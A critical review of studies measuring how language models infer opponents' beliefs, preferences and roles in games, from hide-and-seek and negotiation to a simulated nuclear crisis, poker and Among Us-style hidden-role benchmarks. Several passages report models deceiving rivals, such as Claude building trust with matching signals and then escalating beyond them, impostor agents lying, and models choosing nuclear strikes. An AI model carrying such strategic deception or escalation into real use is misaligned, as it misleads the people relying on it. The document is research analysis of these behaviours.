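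The constant answer's error of 0.011 means that the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 0.10 away from one half. When beliefs are this close to one half, a model that reports strong beliefs will have a larger error than the constant answer, even if it usually gets the direction right. Xie and colleagues note that reports can correlate with the true belief and still have a larger error than the constant. So the models' belief reports were inaccurate, but the models may still have had some sense of which way the opponent leaned.

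Training on the probabilities themselves worked much better. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to state the opponent's true action probability, using 240 ten-round matches and supplying the specification each time. On 60 new matches, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a small test on longer matches of 30 rounds, its error was 0.022, compared with 0.050 for a forecast based on the opponent's past action frequency. The player facing the opponent in these recordings was a program whose preference for action 1 rose and fell in a regular wave, so the opponents were not adapting to a language model.

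When the researchers withheld the specification, the forecast error on another 60 matches rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Part of the increase may be because the prompts were unfamiliar, since every training example had included the specification and the new prompts were shorter and structured differently. Xie and colleagues tested this by training one version of the model further with the specification in every example and another with it in only half. When given only histories, the version trained on the mixture had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the version that always saw the specification in training.

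That gain came from forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2, while forecasts of ToM0, the simplest of the three opponents, got worse. There is no clear evidence that the trained model could forecast ToM2, the opponent with the deepest beliefs, from history alone, because the confidence intervals for the comparison with a constant 50% forecast included zero in both roles.

Another training run shows that an agent can choose moves that fit its forecasts even when the forecasts are bad. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B for accurate probabilities and for consistency between its forecast, the reply it called best and its final move. After training, these three agreed more than 99% of the time. But in 120 live matches, the forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always answering 50%.

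GPT-5.4 was tested on the history-only task, without any special training, in 24 ten-round matches. Its error was 0.064 when it stated only the opponent's action probability and 0.059 when it also had to state the opponent's belief. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 0.015, which would cut the error by almost a quarter, to an increase of 0.008, so 24 matches were too few to settle whether asking for the belief helps.

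The belief reports had about twice the error of a constant answer. A separate predictor, trained on other matches with these opponents, had a forecast error of only 0.019 after seeing the same ten rounds. The histories therefore contain enough information for much better forecasts, at least by a forecaster already trained on such opponents.

### When the belief is supplied

GPT-5.4 can do the opponents' calculations if it has the rules. Xie and colleagues gave it the exact update equations and starting values, and had it update the opponent's state from round to round. On six matches, it produced an action probability within 0.001 of the true one at 52 of 54 points. Nested arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain its difficulty with the history-only task.

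The most direct comparison between inferring a belief and using one covers another 54 decisions, also from six matches. GPT-5.4 received its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief in one version and the true belief from the simulator in the other. It chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimate and in 52 (96.3%) with the true belief. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 with its own estimate to 0.015 with the true belief.

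A third version supplied a belief from a different match as a control, because any number in the prompt might change how carefully a model answers. True beliefs raised the expected payoff by about 0.30 points a round compared with these mismatched ones (interval 0.20 to 0.39), so the correctness of the belief mattered as well as its presence.

Once the agent knows *b*, choosing an action is easy, because in either role it only has to do the opposite of what the opponent expects. If a hider expects the agent to play action 1, the hider will lean towards action 0, and the agent, as seeker, should play 0 to match it. If a seeker expects action 1, the seeker will lean towards action 1, and the agent, as hider, should again play 0. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule about direction could produce the 96.3% result. The result is still good evidence that GPT-5.4 can get from a known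 belief to the right action, and it suggests that most of the difficulty lies in working out the belief.

However, the samples are small. Six matches allow only one for each combination of role and opponent, so all the study's data on, say, a seeker facing ToM2 could come from one unusual match. Resampling whole matches does not fix this, because six matches give only a rough estimate of how much matches vary. The supplied-belief effect is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the differences in finer comparisons, such as whether it helps to ask for more deeply nested beliefs, are too small.

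### Recovering preferences from offers

Researchers can also build an opponent with known preferences. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) does this with programs that negotiate over several issues at once. Each program has a weight for every issue, with the weights adding up to 1, and a value from 0 to 1 for every option within an issue. A deal's worth is the sum, across issues, of the issue's weight times the value of the chosen option. For example, a traveller who gives the destination a weight of 0.7 and the accommodation 0.3, and who values Paris at 1 and a hostel at 0.5, rates a hostel in Paris at 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

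The language model saw only one side's offers and the time remaining at each, and had to state all the weights and values. The researchers then ranked every possible deal by the model's estimates and by the true preferences, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also calculated the typical error in a deal's estimated worth. The test covered both sides of 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds, giving 120 sets of preferences to recover.

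Kuru and colleagues compared eight language models with two simple rules, which they call Frequentist and Scientist. Frequentist raises an issue's weight whenever the opponent leaves that issue unchanged from one offer to the next, and counts early offers more heavily. It values an option by how often the opponent asks for it. Scientist compares blocks of offers instead of single ones. The table shows three of the models, with averages over the five negotiation scenarios.

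| | Ranking, Car | Ranking, Island | Ranking, average | Error in worth, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Scientist | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The models clearly infer a good deal about what the opponent wants, but whether they beat counting depends on the measure. None of the eight matched Frequentist's average ranking, and all eight did worse than both rules in Island, the scenario where the two sides' interests conflict most. Several did better, however, at estimating how much a deal was worth.

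Kuru and colleagues argue that simple pattern recognition cannot do this task, because a negotiator has to tell real preferences from tactical concessions. Frequentist's strong results are hard to reconcile with that claim. The prompt also told the models that early offers reflect true ideals and that issues which rarely change matter more. The rules rely on much the same assumptions, which also suit the opponents, since these programs tend to start from their most preferred outcomes and concede over time. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were therefore partly applying advice that suited these opponents.

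These preferences are also easier to infer than the beliefs in hide-and-seek, because they stay fixed throughout the negotiation and each new offer adds evidence about them. ToM2's belief changes every round, and in live play it changes because of what the agent does.

### Opponents that are not programs

With a scripted opponent, researchers can measure the error in an agent's belief report without relying on anyone's judgement. But Xie and colleagues point out that the simulator's states are exact targets for these algorithms, "not validated human mental states". A person has no stored *b* to look up and, as far as anyone can tell, neither does a language model. Devaine and colleagues offer some reassurance about people, finding that programs of the ToM family described participants' choices better than simpler learning rules did when participants thought they were playing against others.

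The available evidence on language-model opponents covers only how well an agent plays against them, and it is not encouraging. The Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to break even with ToM2 gained 1.9 points a match as seeker against GPT-5.4 but lost 14.7 as hider. Xie and colleagues did not know the true probabilities of GPT-5.4's moves, so they could not tell whether bad forecasts caused the losses.

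Preferences are easier to carry over from scripted opponents to language models, because researchers can assign them in the prompt. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, with 100 negotiations in each condition. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and others had to infer them. A separate language model extracted each agent's beliefs about those priorities from its written reasoning, and the researchers compared them with the assigned weights. Agents without the list identified the priorities better than chance, and agents with it did considerably better.

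The list did not reliably help the side that received it. When only the seller had it, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 on a scale from walking away to the ideal deal, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Chance could explain the seller's drop. A correct belief leads straight to the best move in hide-and-seek, but in a negotiation the agent still has to work out what to ask for in return.

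The assigned preference weights also predicted the language models' behaviour poorly. Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was only weakly related to how much either side was supposed to care about price, but strongly related to the first price mentioned. A scripted negotiator's offers are calculated from its weights, whereas a language model is given its weights in the prompt and may bargain on some other basis. An agent could therefore infer a language model's assigned weights perfectly and still mispredict its next offer.

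## Forecasts recorded while models play one another

Researchers can also have language models forecast one another's moves and compare each forecast with the move that follows. Payne did this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), using a simulated nuclear crisis. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025 version) and Gemini 3 Flash (preview release), each leading one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

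Each turn has three phases. In the *reflection* phase, the model assesses the crisis, how far it can trust the rival's signals, and how well the rival predicts its own moves. In the *forecast* phase, it names the action it expects from the rival, rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and gives its reasons. In the *decision* phase, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may be different. The text from each phase goes into the prompt for the next, so the model has written its forecast before it chooses.

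Both sides move at once, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over, so each has to base its forecast on earlier turns. The prompt lists the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and any older case in which the rival's action went far beyond its signal.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call this design innovative but argue that games between language models provide data on language models, not on how people behave in a crisis. That limits what strategists can learn from the games, but researchers can still use them to test how well models forecast one another.

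Players choose from a ladder of 30 actions. They see only names and descriptions, but Payne gives each rung a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Returning to the start line is 0. Eleven rungs of pressure and conventional war run from 3 (formal protests) to 100 (all-out conventional war). The nuclear rungs are more widely spaced, at 125, 175, 250, 350, 450, 575, 725, 850, 950 and 1,000. The side that escalates further generally gains territory. No model ever chose a rung below zero.

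### What the error figures measure

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (approximate) | 190 | 280 | 180 |
| Mean absolute error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Bias | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| At least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Bias is the average of the actual action minus the forecast. GPT-5.2 forecast less escalation than its rivals chose, and Gemini forecast more. Claude's bias is close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. When Claude underestimated a rival, its forecast was 172 points too low on average.

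The figures don't establish Payne's conclusion that the models were generally accurate predictors, partly because the errors are measured in ladder points and the rungs are unevenly spaced. GPT-5.2's average error of 97 points equals the distance between formal protests and all-out conventional war, which are ten rungs apart. Confusing a single tactical nuclear strike (450) with the next rung up (575) produces a larger error, 125 points. The models were not given the point values, so they could not have chosen their forecasts to keep the error small.

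The share of forecasts within 50 points, which Payne labels "exact", has the same problem. A forecast of 50, which stands for border incursions and reconnaissance flights, counts as exact if the rival does anything from returning to the start line to launching all-out conventional war. A forecast of 450 counts as wrong if it misses by one rung in either direction.

Payne reports no naive baseline, although the prompt gave every model enough information to forecast that its rival would repeat the rival's last move. We can estimate a rough baseline from other figures in the paper. Of about 650 actions, Payne counts 268 at the nuclear level that had a following turn. Even if every player's final action in every game was also nuclear, more than half of all actions lay between 0 and 100. Someone who always forecast 50 would therefore have been "exact" in roughly 52% to 59% of turns. Gemini scored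 51% and GPT-5.2 59%, so only Claude was clearly above this range.

This comparison is crude, because each model faced a different mix of rivals. The constant forecast would look worse on mean absolute error, since it misses every nuclear action by at least 75 points. Forecasting that the rival will repeat its last move might do considerably better on both measures. Payne has put the full results online, so anyone can check this.

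The ranking of the three models is also uncertain. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of its 280 forecasts. If those 80 were off by 20 points on average, the other 200 were off by about 128. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns and supplied only 14 forecasts. Gemini played mostly in deadline games, which may have been harder to forecast.

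### Forecasts at a deadline

Payne writes that the models read each other well in open-ended games but could be catastrophically wrong under a deadline. The published forecast errors cover both kinds of game together, so they don't show how much worse the deadline forecasts were. The evidence for the difference is a set of individual turns, all involving GPT-5.2. In open-ended games its average action was 78, and it lost all four games against other models. In deadline games its average action was 200, and it won six of eight.

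| Game | Forecast of GPT-5.2's action | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: full-scale conventional assault (80) | Tactical nuclear strike (450) |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy cities (850) |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
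| First-strike crisis, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

In the last two games, an accident raised GPT-5.2's action to 1,000. The simulator gives each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three rungs, and only the side that suffers the accident knows about it. No forecaster could have predicted these jumps, but Payne's turn-by-turn account of the regime-survival game lists 1,000 as GPT-5.2's action, so the error figures probably include some accidents. Gemini's forecast on that turn was 625 points below the action GPT-5.2 chose and 900 below the action that occurred.

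The reasoning behind these forecasts often mentioned the danger. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that "desperation may override those constraints". Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike. Payne concludes that the models identified the risk but failed to include it in their forecasts. However, each model had to name a single action, so a forecast can leave out a serious worry about a much higher rung.

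The resource race is the most revealing case because reasoning about the opponent's goals ought to beat extrapolation there. GPT-5.2 had chosen the same conventional assault in each of the previous five turns. Claude cited this record and forecast another assault, as a rule of repeating the last move would have done. To do better, Claude would have had to reason from what GPT-5.2 wanted, given that it was behind with no turns left and the side with more territory would take everything.

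In the regime-survival game, Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons out of fear of Gemini's larger arsenal. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, calls this prediction disastrous.

Still, Payne chose these turns because the forecasts failed. To measure the weakness, a researcher would need every late turn when the rival was losing, including those when it stayed restrained, as forecast.

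The way researchers set up a game also affects how much there is to forecast. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a few crisis games in which the players described their moves freely and set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They had changed both the goals and the menu of actions from Payne's design, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which change mattered. Against rivals as restrained as those in the games without that instruction, a player could score well by always forecasting restraint, without showing any insight into its opponent.

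### Signals, descriptions and projection

Payne also compared each model's public signals with its actions, again treating anything within 50 points as a match.

| | Matched | Went beyond signal | Fell short of signal | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time for actions below 200, but only 27% of the time for actions between 200 and 500. In that higher range, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it later. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because almost any two conventional actions count as a match, while neighbouring nuclear ones mostly don't. Grouping turns by the action taken also raises the share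 of overshoots in the higher range, because a turn with a low signal and a high action is counted there.

Claude's private reasoning supports Payne's interpretation better than the percentages do. On one turn, quoted in Payne's shorter account, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected continued restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. Researchers could test this second-order belief against Payne's records, because the rival wrote down its forecast of Claude's action on the same turn.

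The models' descriptions of one another are less impressive than Payne suggests in calling them remarkably perceptive and saying that they emerged organically. The models were instructed to assess their rivals in the reflection phase, and the prompt supplied some of the content. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The intelligence briefing for that side of the game describes the opposing leader in almost the same words, whichever model plays the part. Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer, but over the whole tournament GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals more often than either other model's did.

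Some descriptions were wrong because of what Payne calls *projection*, in which a model assumes that its rival reasons the way it does. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept escalating beyond its stated intentions and attributed this to "poor self-calibration". It suggested that Claude either misjudged how others would read its choices or could not control its escalation. In Payne's view, a model that valued consistency could not imagine a rival overshooting on purpose. GPT-5.2 also wrote that Claude might be overestimating how much its nuclear signals constrained GPT-5.2. Payne considers this another case of projection, with GPT-5.2 assuming that Claude was making a mistake that GPT-5.2 itself would try to avoid.

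These passages show GPT-5.2 observing a pattern correctly and explaining it wrongly. It is less clear that projection caused the error, because GPT-5.2 attributed incompetence to Claude rather than caution like its own. The biases in the forecasts fit projection better, since restrained GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint and aggressive Gemini expected too much aggression. But a forecaster that expected average behaviour from everyone would also underestimate aggressive rivals and overestimate restrained ones. Researchers could test for projection directly by giving all three models the same recorded game and checking whether each model's forecast leans towards the move it would make itself.

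Accidents produced another kind of mistaken belief about intent. There were 46 of them, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. The rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But accidents affected only about one in six nuclear-level actions, so assuming intent was usually correct. A model could therefore be wrong about why its rival had escalated without having reasoned badly.

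### Labels in poker notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) looked at beliefs that agents wrote down for their own use. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the same May 2025 version that Payne used, played Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on hidden cards. Each session lasted up to 100 hands. In half of the 20 sessions, agents could keep a file of notes between hands. Agents received poker strategy advice in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

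Lin and Hou graded the notes from 0 to 5. A trait such as "aggressive player" earned level 2, a conditional prediction such as "when he checks the turn after betting the flop, he's likely weak" earned level 3, and a note about how the opponent saw the agent earned level 5. Agents with memory reached level 3 or higher in nearly every session, while agents without it stayed at level 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind.

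The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the grades came from the memory files and the agents without memory were told not to create any. They scored zero because they left no notes to grade, and they may still have had beliefs about their opponents. According to the abstract, the behaviour also emerged without explicit prompting, but the agents without strategy advice were prompted to track opponents. The grades depend on what kind of statement a note makes, so a false prediction earns the same grade as a true one. Claude Sonnet 4 did the grading, and GPT-4o agreed with it closely on a sample, but their agreement doesn't show whether the notes were accurate.

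Lin and Hou separately checked the accuracy of 56 labels that agents had given their opponents, by testing whether each opponent differed from the table average in the direction the label implied. Of the 56 labels, 31 (55.4%) were right, which is compatible with guessing (*p* = 0.50). With so few labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 68%, so the result isn't good evidence that the labels were accurate, but it doesn't show that they were worthless either. The test was also hard because all the players were the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences between them to find.

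The strength of a label was more informative than its direction. Agents used more emphatic language about opponents whose play was further from the average, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.005). Lin and Hou take this as evidence that the notes capture real behaviour. But the correlation uses only the size of the difference, so calling an unusually passive opponent "very aggressive" would still strengthen it. Together with the result for direction, it suggests that agents were better at noticing that a player was unusual than at saying how.

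Lin and Hou also asked whether agents changed their play after writing a label. For 43 pairs of agent and opponent, they compared the agent's raising, bet sizes and folding before and after the first label. The average shift was 0.51 on their combined measure, compared with 0.27 for agents without memory, whose play was split at arbitrary points. Lin and Hou describe this as a large effect, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26).

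Small samples could also explain the gap. Agents often wrote their first labels within seven hands, and betting rates calculated from so few hands vary widely by chance. Unless the arbitrary splits came equally early, this alone could make the shift look larger for agents with notes. At most, the comparison links writing a label to a change in play. It doesn't show that the label caused the change or that the new play suited the opponent.

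### Asking small models for the next move

The conditional predictions in the poker notes are forecasts of a sort, but Lin and Hou did not score them against later hands. In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf scored a forecast in every round of a simpler game, using much weaker models. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

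Each game had ten rounds. One prompt asked a model only for its move, and the other also asked what the opponent would do next. The three smallest models played one another and seven scripted opponents, while the three larger ones played only the scripts. The table's last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the opponents' more common move, calculated from the prediction rates that Gunal and colleagues report.

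| Model | Cooperation, move only | Cooperation, move and forecast | Forecast accuracy | Always guessing the commoner move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9% | 7.8% | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.2% | 48.5% | 81% | 52% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 90.3% | 0% | 73% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7% | 54.3% | 79% | 64% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 73.7% | 63% | 53% |
| Falcon-7B | 51.4% | 57.4% | 79% | 64% |

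Llama-3.2-3B's moderate accuracy is unimpressive compared with the constant guess. It predicted defection 97% of the time, and its opponents defected in about two thirds of rounds. Qwen-2.5-3B beat the constant guess by 29 percentage points, which shows real predictive skill, although a rule that used the history of the game would be a tougher comparison. Four of the seven scripts never act at random and the other three act at random with fixed odds, so a forecaster who knew every script would predict their moves correctly about 86% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-7B were not far below that, at 79%.

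The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because in live play each model influences the behaviour it has to forecast. Falcon-3-3B, for example, defected in every round once the prompt asked for a forecast. One of the scripts copies the other player's last move, and another defects for the rest of the game after the other player defects once. Both therefore defected against Falcon-3-3B from the second round onwards, which made them very easy to predict.

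Gunal and colleagues describe the effects on cooperation mostly by model family, with Llama and Falcon becoming more selfish and Qwen staying trusting. The table fits this only loosely, because cooperation fell in the smaller Falcon and Qwen models and rose in the larger ones. The smaller and larger models also came from different generations and faced different opponents, so the study can't separate the effects of family, size and generation.

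Better forecasts did not lead to more points either. Qwen-2.5-3B was the most accurate of the three smallest models but earned the fewest points under the forecasting prompt. This is plausible because defecting earns more points in a single round whatever the other player does, so a forecast of the next move gives no reason to cooperate. Cooperating earns more only if it changes what the opponent does in later rounds, which the prompt did not cover.

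The prompt also asked for the model's own move before its forecast. A language model writes its answer in order, so its move was already fixed when it stated the forecast. In the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues used, the prediction came first and determined the move. The changes in cooperation here must have come from something other than the stated forecast, perhaps just from the mention of an opponent whose choice the model had to predict.

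## Hidden-role games, where beliefs can be checked against assigned roles

When the poker agents called an opponent aggressive, Lin and Hou could check the label only against the average of the table. Hidden-role games give such judgements a definite answer. Mafia, for example, secretly assigns a few players to be mafia and the rest to be villagers. The mafia know one another and kill a villager each night. By day, everyone discusses who the killers are and votes to remove a suspect. A villager's suspicion is a stated belief about another player's role, which largely determines what that player wants. The program running the game stores every role, so researchers can score the suspicion without a judge. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) notes the same advantage in Avalon, another game with secret traitors.

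Researchers have to ask agents for these suspicions, and asking may change the game, as it did when Gunal and colleagues asked small models for forecasts. For example, a villager that has just named a suspect might press the accusation harder. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that avoids this by questioning a copy of the agent's context after every public statement, so the answers never enter the game.

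WOLF, which uses the similar game Werewolf, tests whether players spot individual lies instead of scoring their beliefs about roles. It relies on the speakers' own reports of whether they were honest.

### AmongUs-X

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the video game Among Us. Four or five *crewmates* do tasks around a spaceship with 14 rooms, while one or two *impostors* pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates. Players see only what happens in their own room. When someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and then vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. Impostors win when the living crewmates no longer outnumber them, or when time runs out.

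The thesis covers 8,718 games and 21 models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,920 *self-play* games, one model played every role. In the other 6,798 games, which were *cross-play*, one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors.

Before and after each discussion, every living player states the probability that each other player is an impostor, and how likely it is to vote for each of them. With the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor also asked each model whether a given player was the impostor and recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". In self-play, the two measures of belief were only loosely correlated (0.34).

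AmongUs-X gives its agents a good deal of help. In the original simulator, agents often claimed to have been in rooms they had never visited, and impostors sometimes confessed. AmongUs-X therefore gives each agent a structured record of what it has seen, offers impostors three ready-made lies to choose from, and makes agents rewrite statements that break certain rules. It also checks claims against a log of players' movements and marks some claims "LIE DETECTED" in the listeners' prompts. Mirakhor tested how the memory, debate and speech aids affected play, but not whether the belief questions affected it.

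Mirakhor calculates eight metrics. In the table, "distance" means the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Average squared difference between an agent's stated probabilities and the true roles (1 for impostor, 0 for crewmate); *detection skill* is 1 minus this |
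| Deceptive efficacy | Crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor before the discussion, minus their average suspicion after it |
| Social influence | Distance between the other players' average voting intentions before and after the discussion |
| Belief volatility | Distance between an agent's own suspicions before and after the discussion, scaled to add up to 1 |
| Intra-faction consensus | 1 if one side's voting intentions all fall on one target, 0 if they are evenly spread |
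| Alibi grounding | Rooms an agent both claimed and visited, as a share of all the rooms it claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Square root of the product of two quantities: how far apart players on one side moved (as a share of the map's width) and how much the rooms they claimed overlap |
| Objective viability | Harmonic mean of progress (share of tasks done or crewmates killed) and share of the game survived |

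Only detection accuracy tests whether a stated belief is true. The name "social influence" is misleading, because the metric measures how much everyone else's votes changed, regardless of who changed them. All the speakers at a meeting therefore get similar scores.

### Suspicion against a base rate

Detection accuracy is a Brier score for predictions of players' roles, scaled so that higher is better. In self-play, it ranged from 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a crewmate who faces four other players, one of them an impostor, can score 0.81 by giving each a 25% chance of being the impostor.

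Lucky guesses are also common in small groups. A random guess among those four players is right 25% of the time. With two impostors among five other players, it is right 40% of the time, and more often as crewmates die.

Mirakhor reports no such baseline for detection skill, but gives the share of impostors among the players that open-weight models judged in self-play. We can use that share to estimate the score of an agent that always states it as the probability that a player is an impostor.

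| Game | Share of impostors | Skill from always stating that share | Average skill of the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 23% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 20% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 37% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 32% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The models had some idea who was guilty when there was one impostor, but with two they did no better on average than the constant answer. Mirakhor's statement that "detection is solved" therefore goes too far. Impostors won only 7% of the single-impostor games but 54% and 35% of the games with two. Mirakhor attributes this to two impostors being able to cover for each other and argues that crewmates became only modestly worse at detection, but they lost their whole advantage over the constant answer.

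Overconfidence may explain part of this loss. In games with two impostors and four crewmates, the open-weight models' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 17 percentage points on average. Some models may have ranked the suspects sensibly but exaggerated how sure they were.

Mirakhor nevertheless concludes that the stated beliefs are well calibrated, because the average gap in cross-play was under two percentage points for every model. That result is hard to accept, because only 2% to 6% of the players judged in the cross-play calibration data were impostors, while the rules require at least 20% of the other players at any meeting to be impostors. The squared errors reported with the calibration results are also far smaller than the cross-play detection scores imply. The calibration data therefore seem to include something other than crewmates' judgements of other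 living players. In the self-play data, where the shares of impostors are plausible, the average gap was about 11 percentage points.

### Whether the impostors deceived anyone

Deceptive efficacy was negative for every model in self-play, from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This means that, on average, crewmates suspected an impostor more after a discussion than before it. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone as this metric defines deception.

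Average suspicion of an impostor should rise whenever a discussion contains useful information, even if the impostor lies well. Suppose a crewmate suspects four players equally, at 25% each. The discussion then produces a clue that points to the real impostor 60% of the time and otherwise to one of the three innocent players at random. A crewmate who reasons correctly will put 60% on whoever the clue points to and about 13% on each of the others. Average suspicion of the impostor rises from 25% to 41%, which gives a deceptive efficacy of −0.16. But in the 40% of meetings where the clue points to an innocent player, suspicion of the impostor falls from 25% to about 13%.

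The spread of the results also supports this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average of −0.005 came from 311 cases with a standard deviation of 0.15, so suspicion must have fallen in many of them. The simulator's lie warnings also put impostors at a disadvantage. To measure a lie's effect, researchers would need to replay the same meeting with the impostor saying something else, or nothing.

Earlier studies suggest the opposite. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they found reasoning models were often excellent at deceiving but worse at detecting deception, as measured by "Deception Elo". Elo ratings come from wins and losses, so an impostor can earn a high rating without changing anyone's mind. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

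### How the metrics relate to winning

Mirakhor used the cross-play games to test whether ratings based on wins reflect these skills. Each of 20 models got one rating as crewmate and one as impostor, based on the log-odds of its win rate in that role. Mirakhor repeated the analysis with Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, two rating systems that take account of the opponent. The table shows correlations across the models.

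| Rating | Crewmates: detection skill | Impostors: deceptive efficacy | Impostors: objective viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Models that identified impostors well also tended to win as crewmates, though the correlation drops by almost half once the rating adjusts for the opponents each model faced. This adjustment matters because each model met only a few of the others, and a crew facing clumsy impostors will both identify them more easily and win more often. Crewmates' win rates correlated as closely with agreement on whom to vote for (0.83) as with detection.

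The data are too thin to support Mirakhor's conclusion that win-based ratings miss impostors' deception entirely. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.10 to 0.42, based on resampling games and meetings while keeping the same 20 models. If we treat the models as a sample too, the interval widens to roughly −0.25 to 0.60. In both single-impostor game sizes, deceptive efficacy had a slightly higher correlation with the rating than objective viability did (0.36 against 0.35, and 0.48 against 0.40), although Mirakhor writes that survival matters more than deception in all four sizes. Objective viability also has a built-in advantage because it counts kills, and killing crewmates is how impostors come to outnumber them.

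In self-play, impostors' win rates correlated with deceptive efficacy at 0.65. This is weak evidence that deception wins games, because the same model also plays the crewmates. If it is bad at detection, its impostors attract less suspicion and win more often without being better liars.

A stronger objection to ratings is that one number per model cannot represent an advantage that comes from the role. In 26 of the 37 pairs in which each model played both roles against the other, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them. A win rate also does not show whether an impostor talked its way out of suspicion or hid until time ran out.

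### Arenas that rank agents by results

Larger competitions mostly record results and play. *MINDGAMES* reports a competition of four games that drew 944 agents from 76 teams and rated the agents with TrueSkill. One of the games was Secret Mafia, played with two mafia, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The organisers logged what each agent observed and did, and who won, but did not ask agents whom they suspected.

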